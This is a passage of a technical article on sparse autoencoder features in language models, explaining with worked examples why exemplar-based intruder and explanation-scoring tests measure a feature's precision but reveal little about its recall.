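# Precision without recall in exemplar-based tests of sparse dictionary features

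## Sparse dictionary features, precision and recall

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list called the dictionary (many papers say "latent" instead of "feature"). Researchers use these dictionaries to find out which concepts a language model represents at some point in its computation. A concept here is a property that a person can recognise, such as "mentions the Golden Gate Bridge" or "starts with S".

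The features come without labels. To learn what a feature tracks, people look at its exemplars, the texts or images on which it fires, and write down what these have in common. This can establish that the concept is present when the feature fires. But exemplars provide almost no evidence about whether the feature fires when the concept is present, because they don't include the texts or images on which it didn't fire.

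### How the autoencoder works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of numbers for each token at every layer. Neurons are difficult units to study because a single neuron tends to be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction in the space of activations and the directions overlap slightly. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions.

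Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form as an encoder and a decoder:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $h$ is a longer vector with one entry per feature, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature fires on $x$ only when a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ exceeds a threshold. On most inputs, the feature's entry in $h$ is exactly zero. One row of $W_E$ and its bias determine when a feature fires, and one column of $W_D$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Because these weights are separate, a feature can have the right direction and still fire on the wrong set of inputs.

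Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the feature activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes most of them to zero. The sum is a substitute for L0, the average number of features active on one input, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because a count changes in jumps. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. The standard form also holds the columns of $W_D$ at a fixed length. Otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every entry of $h$ and enlarging $W_D$ to compensate, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features.

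No term in the loss refers to a concept. Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few, small activations, so a feature can stay inactive without raising the loss if another feature supplies what it would have contributed. This leads to feature absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. A low loss also does not guarantee an interpretable dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly and still provide no insight into the model.

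Width is the number of features in the dictionary, and it has grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a one-layer model with 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is less than one in 100,000 in the widest dictionary. About 65% of the features in that dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which still leaves almost 12 million to interpret.

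### Reading a feature from its exemplars

Sparse dictionaries are trained without labels, and the true internal features of a language model, if it has any, are unknown, so there is no ground truth to compare the learned features against. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) creates a ground truth by building artificial activations from 16,384 known directions. It trains a dictionary on these activations, matches each learned feature to the nearest true direction and counts how often the two agree.

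The remaining way to interpret a feature is to observe when it fires. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature they discuss with exemplars from the 20 text inputs that activate it most strongly. For feature 31164353 of their widest dictionary, these are passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so they call it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Because there are millions of features, researchers often have a language model read the exemplars and write the descriptions. Other tests ask a judge whether the exemplars belong together. In an intruder test, for instance, the judge tries to pick out one example on which the feature does not fire.

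Activating examples show "what a feature does but not what it fails to do" (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*). The paper gives the example of a feature whose exemplars are all harmful requests. If the feature fires on every harmful request, tracing its role in the network could reveal how the model handles such requests in general. If it fires on only some of them, tracing it explains only those. The problem is even clearer in monitoring, which Bricken and colleagues list among the uses of a good dictionary, because a monitor built on a feature that fires on only some harmful requests would raise no alarm on the rest.

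### Precision, recall and prevalence

Treat the feature as a yes-or-no detector. Let $F$ mean that it fires on an input and $C$ that the concept is present there.

- Precision is $P(C \mid F)$, the probability that the concept is present given that the feature fires.
- Recall is $P(F \mid C)$, the probability that the feature fires given that the concept is present.
- Prevalence is $P(C)$, the share of all inputs in which the concept is present.
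- A missed case is an input that has the concept but on which the feature is silent.

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 text snippets in a collection contain the concept, and the feature fires on 100 of those 1,000 and on no other snippets.

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Feature silent | 900 | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

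Precision is 100 out of 100, or 100%. Recall is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. There are 900 missed cases. (Plain accuracy would hide them too: feature and concept agree on 99.1% of the snippets.)

A second feature might fire on all 1,000 snippets with the concept and on nothing else. A page of 20 exemplars from either feature would contain 20 snippets with the concept. Because this result is certain for both features, it gives no evidence about which one the page shows. The result would also be certain for a feature that fired on only 20 snippets in the whole collection, with a recall of 2%.

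If the concept is "bridges" and every exemplar is about the same bridge, a careful reader can notice this and narrow the label. But this works only if there are many missed cases and they have a visible pattern. Suppose a feature fires on 950 of the 1,000 and misses the 50 that contain one particular word. Even if the feature had full recall, twenty random exemplars would include none of those 50 more than a third of the time, so the reader can't conclude from their absence that the feature misses them.

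The definitions are linked by an identity that locates the difficulty:

$$\text{recall} = \text{precision} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(C)}$$

Exemplars give an estimate of precision, and $P(F)$, the rate at which the feature fires, is easy to count by running the model over a corpus. The only other quantity needed to calculate recall is the prevalence, which is missing. In the table, recall is 100% × 0.1% / 1% = 10%.

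For example, Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up just 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. This is strong evidence of precision, but it doesn't determine recall. Recall would be 100% if the feature fired on 0.16% of all tokens, but only 10% if it fired on 0.016%. Prevalence is easy to measure for Arabic because a program can recognise the characters, whereas for "discussions of neuroscience" somebody has to read the texts and decide.

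The 81% figure also depends on how strongly the feature must activate to count as firing. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% of those where its activation exceeded 5, so counting only strong activations gives higher precision. Recall falls or stays the same, since a stricter threshold can only add missed cases. Top-ranked exemplars come from the range where precision is highest.

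Greater sparsity also seems to raise precision and lower recall. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested features as detectors of a word's first letter. They found that dictionaries with a low L0 tended to yield features with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to do the reverse. Anyone who compared those dictionaries on precision alone would have preferred the sparser ones and missed their lower recall.

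### The two meanings of "specificity"

Anthropic's researchers call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". Sensitivity means the same thing in medicine, but specificity does not. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* defines specificity as the proportion of people without a condition who correctly test negative. In the notation above, this is the true-negative rate, $P(\text{not } F \mid \text{not } C)$. The medical term for precision is positive predictive value.

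Precision and the true-negative rate can differ greatly when the concept is rare. If the feature in the table fired on the same 100 snippets with the concept and also on 900 without it, its true-negative rate would be 98,100 out of 99,000, or 99.1%. Its precision would be 100 out of 1,000, or 10%, and nine exemplars in ten would be about something else. Any feature that seldom fires will have a high true-negative rate, whatever it fires on. Precision is therefore more informative, and Anthropic's researchers chose it, though under a confusing name.

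Medical statisticians usually treat sensitivity and the true-negative rate as stable properties of a test, whereas positive predictive value changes with prevalence. The same applies to features, so a feature's precision depends on the corpus in which it is measured. If the concept in the altered table became ten times as common and the feature's two error rates stayed the same, its precision would rise from 10% to about 55%.

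### Why precision came first

In early work on sparse dictionary features, Bricken and colleagues set out to establish both high specificity and high sensitivity (recall) for four features, which responded to Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). They chose these contexts because a program can score how likely a string is to belong to one of them. The Arabic feature's activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the script score over 40 million tokens, a figure that reflects precision and recall together. In a random sample, they also found that the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that another Arabic feature fired in exactly those places.

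Still, they put more effort into specificity, which they considered "more important for ruling out polysemanticity". This was reasonable at the time, because they had to show that the new method's features were more precise than neurons, which had been criticized for firing on unrelated things.

The larger study of Claude 3 Sonnet dealt with more abstract concepts, which can't be identified by counting characters. Templeton and colleagues tried to establish two claims about each feature they examined closely: that the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly. For the first, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 activating texts per feature on a scale from 0 to 3. For the second, they forced features to extreme values. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times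 its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This is striking evidence about the feature's direction, but it doesn't test when the encoder activates the feature, because the experimenters set the activation by hand. A feature with a recall of 10% could therefore pass the same test.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledged the omission and gave two reasons why they found sensitivity harder to quantify. It is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and a feature may track something narrower than its exemplars reveal, in which case it will not respond reliably to text chosen by its label. They did make one basic check, using the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features. This is good evidence that the feature does not depend on English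 wording. But an encyclopedia's opening sentence is a very easy case, and the check does not show how often the feature fires on passing or indirect references.

Two months later, a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) stated outright that it had been "easier to evaluate a feature's specificity to a concept than its sensitivity". The note attributes the difficulty of evaluating sensitivity to the need to judge whether a possibly vague concept is present across a large corpus, and goes on to measure recall by having Claude filter real text for a concept. In the original table, a reader can check precision by reading only some of the 100 snippets on which the feature fires. To find missed cases, the reader has to search the other 99,900, where about one snippet in 111 is a missed case. The search would take far longer for a concept as rare as a single bridge.

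## Why an intruder test does not register missed cases

An intruder test avoids that search and doesn't need a label for the feature. If a judge does far better than chance at picking out the one text that doesn't activate the feature, the exemplars have something in common that this text lacks. But because of how researchers choose the texts, the result could be almost the same if the feature failed to activate on nine tenths of the texts that have this property.

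### How the test works

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced the intruder test in *Reading Tea Leaves* to evaluate topic models, which are programs that find themes in a collection of documents. They showed people a theme's five most probable words and one word that was improbable in that theme but probable in another. They called the share of people who picked out the added word "model precision".

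Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, adapted the task to sparse dictionaries. One trial has four steps:

1. Sort the texts on which the feature fires by the strength of the activation, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and choose one decile at random.
2. Draw four exemplars of 32 tokens each from that decile, and highlight the tokens on which the feature fires.
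3. Draw an intruder from the texts on which other features fire but this one doesn't. Highlight random tokens in it, about as many as the exemplars have on average.
4. Show the five texts as a numbered list to a judge, who gives the number of the intruder.

A judge who guesses will be right 20% of the time. The feature's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over the deciles.

In the version published under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Paulo and Belrose (2026) applied the test to 105 features from four dictionaries, which they had trained on a small language model called SmolLM2. They acted as the human judges themselves and usually saw 10 to 20 trials per feature. Their accuracy was 64% on average and 78% in the highest deciles. A third of the features scored above 80%, and only one in seven scored below 30%. (The 2025 version covered 56 features, with an average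 of 65% and the same 78% at the top.)

A language model can do most of the judging. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged 50 trials for each of the 105 features, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores. On a smaller set of 40 features, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. The correlations on this smaller set are rough because each feature had only three to five trials. The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker judge, was right only 27% of the time, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the exemplars are incoherent.

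This is good evidence that many features have coherent exemplars, and that a strong model can stand in for a person when there are too many features to read.

### What the score depends on

The exemplars are a sample from $P(x \mid F)$, the distribution of texts on which the feature fires. The intruder is a sample from $P(x \mid \text{not } F)$, the distribution of texts on which it doesn't. Each trial has four exemplars and one intruder, regardless of whether the feature fires on one text in ten or one in a million, so it gives no information about $P(F)$, the rate at which the feature fires. Without this rate, even a judge who knew how common the concept is couldn't work out the recall.

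Missed cases can still affect the score in two ways. They can change the mixture of exemplars, if the cases that remain are not typical of the concept, or they can turn up as intruders. The share of intruders that carry the concept is

$$P(C \mid \text{not } F) = \frac{(1 - \text{recall}) \times P(C)}{1 - P(F)}$$

The probability that a text is a missed case, given that the feature is inactive on it, is the share of all texts that are missed cases divided by the share on which the feature is inactive. If the concept is rare, this probability is tiny, even when the feature misses most instances of the concept.

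In the earlier collection of 100,000 snippets, if the feature that fires on exactly the 1,000 with the concept is silenced on a random 900 of them, its recall falls to 10% but its precision stays at 100%. The remaining 100 snippets are a random sample of the original 1,000, so the exemplars cover the same subjects in the same proportions as before. The spread of activation strengths is also unchanged, so this holds within each decile. The four exemplars in a trial therefore cannot reveal that the feature now misses 900 cases.

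The intruders do change slightly. None of them had the concept before, and now 900 out of 99,900 do, or about 0.9%. Suppose the judge used to be right 90% of the time and has to guess whenever the intruder also has the concept. The new accuracy is

$$0.991 \times 90\% + 0.009 \times 20\% \approx 89.4\%$$

So losing nine tenths of its recall lowers the feature's score by 0.6 points. This calculation is an illustration based on the definitions, not a result from Paulo and Belrose. With 50 trials, the standard error of an accuracy of 90% is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/50}$, or about 4 points, which is about seven times the drop. Reducing the standard error to 0.6 points would take roughly 2,300 trials, and even then the experimenter would have to know what the score would have been with full recall. Averaging over many features reduces the error faster, but a difference of 0.6 points between two dictionaries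 could have many other causes.

The same calculation for other prevalences, again with perfect precision and a recall of 10%, shows when missed cases would matter:

| Prevalence of the concept | Intruders with the concept | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 89.9% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 83.6% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 56.8% |

If a feature missed many cases of a concept present in half of all texts, its score would fall sharply. But most sparse features fire far too rarely for this to happen. In the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, the average feature was active on fewer than one token in 100,000. If such a feature had perfect precision and 10% recall, its concept would be present in fewer than one token in 10,000, and so in at most about 0.3% of 32-token texts. Even when the score does fall, it doesn't show whether the feature misses cases or its exemplars have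 little in common.

### Gaps that follow a pattern

Real features are unlikely to miss cases at random. Absorption, for example, can remove a whole kind of case from a general feature. Such gaps can make the exemplars look more uniform.

Suppose a feature fires on texts about road bridges, railway viaducts and garden footbridges. Four random exemplars might be varied enough that a judge could mistake a garden footbridge for the intruder. If other features take over the viaducts and footbridges, this feature's exemplars will all be about road bridges, and the judge's task becomes easier. In the example at 1% prevalence, missed cases among the intruders lower the score by 0.6 points, so if the more uniform exemplars raised it by just one point, the score would rise even though recall had fallen.

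A second cause is the TopK design, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features on each input, so a feature can fail to fire because others score slightly higher. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) adapted a measure of sensitivity from Tian and colleagues. They collected texts on which a feature fired, paraphrased them, and counted how often the feature still fired. In a dictionary trained on GPT-2, an early language model, features whose score had been closest to the cutoff failed to fire on the paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

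If activations near the cutoff tend to be less typical of the concept, as weak activations often are, a feature that loses them will keep its most typical exemplars. The study did not run an intruder test to check this last step. A feature that stops activating on a paraphrase has not necessarily missed a case, since some features track a particular wording, which the paraphrase removes. Still, the gap between 94.1% and 0.6% is hard to explain if activations were lost at random.

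The losses were also concentrated in rare features, which Huang and colleagues defined as active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the share of paraphrases on which these features stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Dictionary width made little difference. This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries tend to have lower recall, but the two studies measured different things. Chanin and colleagues started from all words with a given first letter, whereas Huang and colleagues started from texts on which the feature already fired. A larger $k$ can make more features active while leaving many of them close to the cutoff.

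### What a protein model adds

The thinned feature is hypothetical, but a study of proteins allows a direct comparison between intruder scores and recall. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Each "text" was a stretch of 33 residues, the amino acids that make up a protein chain. Because there are only 20 standard amino acids and the sequences are known, a program can find every case of a concept such as "histidine".

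Jedryszek and Crook tested 141 features, and 17 passed, meaning that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the intruder at least half the time. For each of the 17, they calculated recall on the amino acid on which the feature fired most often. Recall ranged from 0.1% for a feature that fired on asparagine to 97.7% for one that fired on tryptophan, and it was below 10% for 14 of the 17. These figures are low partly because an activation had to reach 60% of the feature's maximum to count as firing. But when they halved that threshold, ten of the 17 still had a recall of at most 18%.

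Some of these features track something narrower than an amino acid. One fired on only 0.3% of histidines but on nine of the 23 in a particular functional motif, so its recall for the motif was 39%. Whether its failure to fire on other histidines counts as an error depends on the label, but in either case the intruder score does not measure the share of an amino acid's occurrences on which a feature fires.

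Among the 25 features that fired mostly on a single amino acid, however, the judge's accuracy rose with recall (rank correlation 0.77), so intruder scores and recall can be related in practice. To find out why, Jedryszek and Crook replaced the judge with a simple rule that compared only the highlighted residues. The rule had no information about where the feature did not fire, yet its accuracy rose with recall almost as much (correlation 0.72). Part of the explanation is that features with high recall also had purer exemplars, which accounted for most of the rule's dependence on recall but less of the judge's. Jedryszek and Crook couldn't fully explain the remainder. A high score may therefore be weak indirect evidence of recall among features of this type, but features with recalls of 0.1% and 97.7% both passed.

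Their data also support the assumption that a judge has to guess when the intruder has the same property as the exemplars. In 150 trials, the most common amino acid among the highlighted residues happened to be the same in the intruder and the exemplars. The judge was right in 15.3% of these trials, no better than chance, compared with 34.6% of the other trials for the same features.

In Paulo and Belrose's version, however, the judge may not need to guess, because the intruder's highlighted tokens are random. Suppose the exemplars have "Golden Gate" highlighted, and the intruder mentions the bridge but has "of" and "yesterday" highlighted. The judge can then pick the intruder for its odd highlights, and the trial counts as a success even though the intruder is a missed case. When Jedryszek and Crook placed the intruder's highlights at random, a rule that used only the highlights' positions,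 not the residues, was right 80.4% of the time. Their exemplars were centred on the strongest activation, which made the rule unusually effective, so the figure may not carry over to text. In their main experiment, they copied the positions from a real exemplar, and the rule's accuracy fell to 20.4%.

Intruders can also have the opposite fault, where the feature fires on the intruder. Jedryszek and Crook didn't check that the feature was silent on every residue of the intruder, and it fired somewhere inside 329 of 5,640 intruders (5.8%). Discarding those trials changed the judge's overall accuracy only from 34.3% to 34.0%. This fault is easy to detect by running the autoencoder on the intruder, but to detect a missed case among the intruders, someone has to decide whether the concept is present.

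Jedryszek and Crook suggest using intruders that match the exemplars in their amino acids, so that a judge could succeed only by recognising the surrounding context. In a similar test for text, the exemplars might be about bridges, and the intruder would be another text about a bridge that does not activate the feature. Missed cases would have a large effect on the score. But the experimenter would first have to find such texts, which means doing the search that the original test avoids.

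### Why sampling by decile does not help

Paulo and Belrose's use of deciles solves a different problem, the bias of top exemplars towards strong activations. Templeton and colleagues report that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming the feature after the strong cases. On its reading of Anthropic's ratings, the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge, and the label fits fewer than 10% of activations. The 10% figure is estimated by eye from a graph, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

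Coherent top exemplars are weaker evidence than high precision, because precision also counts weak activations. A feature's top 20 exemplars could all fit its label even if its precision were 10%.

Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection, replying that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour and that they don't expect very weak ones to be especially meaningful. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to explain or steer the model, but it is less helpful for monitoring. The forum post gives the example of a feature for errors in code. An alarm that sounded whenever this feature fired would produce too many false positives, and one with a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

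Sampling by decile largely removes the bias towards strong activations, because the weakest tenth of a feature's activations counts as much as the strongest. This makes the test more demanding than one that uses only top exemplars. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the lowest, but was well above chance even in the lowest. However, the deciles cover only activations above zero. A missed case has an activation of exactly zero, so it falls in none of the ten groups, and reweighting them cannot include it.

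The averaged score does not measure precision either, because all four exemplars in a trial come from the same decile and the judge never compares a strong activation with a weak one. A feature could fire strongly on the Golden Gate Bridge and weakly on monuments in general and still pass in every decile, even though only a very broad label would describe both groups well.

Paulo and Belrose tested whether a feature means the same thing at every activation strength. In their variant of the intruder test, the feature fires on all five texts, but one text comes from a different decile. If the feature's meaning were constant, the judge could only guess. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, picked out a text from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time. With one strong activation among four weak ones, it was right only about 13% of the time, worse than guessing. They conclude that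 most features can't be both binary and limited to a single meaning. A label based on the top exemplars may therefore fail to describe the weaker activations, even for a feature that does well in every decile.

The forum post also proposes searching a corpus for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature fires on it. This check starts from cases of the concept instead of from the feature, so it measures recall, at least for the most explicit mentions of the bridge, although the post calls it a test of specificity.

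## What explanation-based scores measure

A more widely used kind of test does need a label. One language model reads a feature's exemplars and writes an explanation, a short description such as "references to bridges". Another model reads the explanation and predicts which texts the feature fires on. The feature doesn't fire on some of these texts, so in principle the test could reveal missed cases. But researchers usually pick the non-firing texts at random, so too few of them are missed cases to affect the score.

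### From exemplars to a score

OpenAI researchers developed the method in 2023 to explain individual neurons. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, applied it to sparse dictionaries on a large scale. They ran a language model over 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 exemplars of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked for an explanation. A scoring model then used the explanation to make predictions, in one of several ways:

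- In simulation, it predicts how strongly the feature activates on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.
- In detection, it reads whole texts and predicts for each one whether the feature fires anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, it reads texts in which some tokens are marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation.

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations using 100 texts on which the feature fires, ten from each decile, and 100 on which it is silent. Median detection accuracy was about 75%, compared with 51% for random explanations. Fuzzing scores also had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human ratings of 81 explanations, so the scores carry information about how well an explanation fits.

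*SAEBench* contains a smaller detection test, which Karvonen and colleagues ran on 1,000 features per dictionary. For each feature, the judge, GPT-4o mini, receives 14 unmarked windows of text. Ten are random, two have the highest activations, and two are importance-weighted, meaning they are sampled with probability proportional to activation. The four firing windows therefore favour strong activations. The score is the share of the 14 windows that the judge classifies correctly.

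### Precision and recall change places

In a 2024 blog post about an early version of this pipeline, the research group EleutherAI asks for explanations with high precision and high recall. Precision and recall here refer to how well the explanation predicts the feature, not how well the feature detects the concept.

Suppose the explanation names the concept exactly and the scoring model applies it without error, so it predicts firing whenever the concept is present. The explanation's recall is the share of firing texts that it identifies, which is $P(C \mid F)$. Its precision is the share of its "fires" predictions that are right, which is $P(F \mid C)$. These are the same two quantities with their names exchanged:

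| Quantity | Name for the feature | Name for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| $P(C \mid F)$ | Precision | Recall |
| $P(F \mid C)$ | Recall | Precision |

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" has high recall, because it covers every text where the feature fires, but low precision, because it also covers many uses of the word where the feature does not fire. Equivalently, the feature has high precision and low recall for the concept "the word 'stop'".

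In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) give formulas for recall and precision and apply them to six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat. The explanation "animal" has 100% recall because the neuron fires only on animals, and 50% precision because it fires on half of them. They point out that asking people whether the top exemplars fit a label measures only the explanation's recall. In this example, "pet" and "animal" would both get full marks.

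*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the *SAEBench* score "average precision", but the formula it gives is for accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct.

Paulo and colleagues state that detection measures both the precision and the recall of an explanation, because the test includes silent texts. Detection does not measure the recall of the feature, however, because half of the test's texts are firing ones. It would if the test contained firing and silent texts in the same proportions as the corpus.

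### What a balanced test set hides

Take again the feature with perfect precision and 10% recall, whose concept is present in 1% of texts. Suppose its explanation names the concept exactly and the judge applies it without error. (The papers do not report the calculations that follow. They are illustrations based on the definitions.)

In a test with 100 firing and 100 silent texts, the judge correctly says "fires" for all 100 firing texts. As before, about 0.9% of silent texts are missed cases, so on average the judge also says "fires" for 0.9 of the silent ones. The explanation's precision in the test is therefore

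$$\frac{100}{100 + 0.9} \approx 99\%$$

Across the corpus, the explanation predicts firing on 1% of texts and the feature fires on 0.1%, so the true precision is 10%. The test gives the wrong answer because firing texts make up 50% of its sample, compared with 0.1% of the corpus.

| | Balanced test | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation's recall (feature's precision) | 100% | 100% |
| Explanation's precision (feature's recall) | 99.1% | 10% |
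| F1 score | 99.6% | 18% |

The F1 score combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether scores on 18 metrics fall when a label becomes far too narrow or far too broad. Only five passed, including F1, but the table shows that a good metric can't make up for an unrepresentative sample. They also found that correlation, another of the five, fails when the sample mixes top-activating and random texts, as is usual in simulation.

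It is possible to correct for the balance. Let $r$ be the share of firing texts, and $q$ the share of silent texts, for which the judge says "fires". Then

$$\text{explanation's precision} = \frac{r \, P(F)}{r \, P(F) + q \, (1 - P(F))}$$

With $r$ = 100%, $q$ = 0.9% and $P(F)$ = 0.1%, the formula gives the correct recall of 10%. But $q$ is hard to measure. A random sample of 100 silent texts contains no missed cases about 40% of the time, and the formula then gives 100%. If the sample contains exactly one, the formula gives 9%. Estimating $q$ with a standard error of a tenth of its true value would take around 11,000 silent texts.

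Errors by the judge are an even bigger problem. Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of texts and has full recall, but the judge wrongly labels 1% of silent texts as firing. The formula then gives a recall of 9%, about what it would give for a feature that misses nine tenths of its cases. Real judges are unlikely to be accurate enough, since the median accuracy in Paulo and colleagues' tests was about 75%.

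In *SAEBench*, the ten random windows contain 0.09 missed cases on average. These lower expected accuracy by 0.09 out of 14, or about 0.6 percentage points, whereas one wrong answer lowers accuracy by 7 points. In 91% of tests, the ten windows would contain no missed case, and the feature would get the same score as one with full recall. Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest that this matters in practice, because wider dictionaries generally had higher explanation scores but also more feature absorption.

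The test does penalize an overly broad explanation if what it describes is common. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top exemplars mention food. An explanation written from these exemplars had a detection accuracy of 89%. An explanation written from exemplars across the whole range of activations instead described words next to prepositions and articles, and its accuracy was only 54%. Almost every text contains a preposition, so this explanation wrongly predicts firing on many of the texts where the feature does not fire.

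For a rarer concept, a broader explanation can raise the score. Another feature's top exemplars led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things, which scored 74% accuracy. An explanation based on the whole range of activations added cushions, zones, "buff" and the television character Buffy, and accuracy rose to 93%. The broader explanation describes the exemplars better because it covers more of the texts on which the feature fires. But the 93% doesn't show whether the feature fires on most mentions of cushions, because few of the test texts on which it doesn't fire would mention one.

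### Negatives that resemble the concept

One remedy is to replace the random silent texts with harder ones. EleutherAI proposed using texts that activate a feature whose decoder direction is close to that of the feature under test. It reports in its post that its method did not properly account for features that fire together, and it leaves the results to an appendix. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 50 random silent texts per feature and up to 50 silent texts on which a feature with a similar decoder fires.

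Texts that activate a more specific feature are a sensible place to look for cases that a general feature misses. If a feature for the word "short" fires in place of a feature for words that start with S, the texts that activate the "short" feature are missed cases of the general one. Given the explanation "words that start with S", the judge will wrongly predict that the general feature fires on each of these texts.

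The resulting score still doesn't estimate recall. Suppose half of the hard negatives contain the concept. With 50 firing texts and 50 hard negatives, a perfect judge says "fires" 75 times and is right 50 times, so the explanation's precision is 67%. A feature with 90% recall and one with 10% recall would get the same score, because the experimenter has fixed the proportions. Hard negatives can show that the feature misses cases and what kinds of text it misses, but not how common those cases are.

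The result also depends on how the experimenter defines similarity between features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) proposes a discrimination score that compares each feature with the features that most often fire on the same texts. The judge sees one text that activates only the feature under test and one that activates only a neighbour, and should rate the first as the better fit to the explanation. An explanation that is equally true of both features scores about 50%. But this rule would not select a feature that always fires instead of the one under test, because the two never fire on the same text. Similarity between decoder directions is better suited to finding such a feature, because in absorption the specific feature's decoder direction includes the general feature's direction.

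McCann examined the labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features, but did not run the discrimination score. The label "plural nouns" occurred 101 times, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. Shared labels are a reason to suspect that some labels are too broad. They don't prove that features miss cases their labels cover, since many features with the same label come from different layers or models and could fire on the same words.

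### Contrastive and sort evaluations

Anthropic's researchers proposed two other tests in August 2024. Both give the judge a feature's exemplars instead of a written explanation. They proposed the first, the contrastive evaluation, in response to a problem with recall. They had found that a "flower" feature, for example, might fire on a description of one kind of flower but not another. They took this as a sign that either the feature or their interpretation of it was imprecise.

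For this test, a language model writes pairs of sentences for about 100 concepts, from photosynthesis to planned obsolescence. One sentence involves the concept, and the other is as similar as possible without involving it. Each trial uses a feature that fires on exactly one of the two sentences, and the judge must predict which one.

In this design, some missed cases can lower the score, while others don't affect it. If both sentences mention flowers and the "flower" feature fires on only one, the judge has little basis for a decision and the score tends to fall. But if only one sentence mentions a flower and the feature fires on neither, the pair can't be used as a trial for that feature, so the missed case has no effect on the score. A feature that fired on very few flowers would mostly produce pairs of this second kind.

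In the sort evaluation, the judge sees exemplars from two features and one more text that activates one of them, and predicts which feature it activates. If the two features are closely related, a wrong answer may reveal a text that fits the other feature but doesn't activate it. For example, the judge might choose a general flower feature for a text about roses that activates only a rose feature. This would seldom happen with unrelated features, and Anthropic's comparison of six dictionary designs used randomly selected pairs.

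The researchers found that the newer designs did better than the standard one on these tests, but that the tests probably couldn't distinguish the newer designs from each other.

### Writing new text from the explanation

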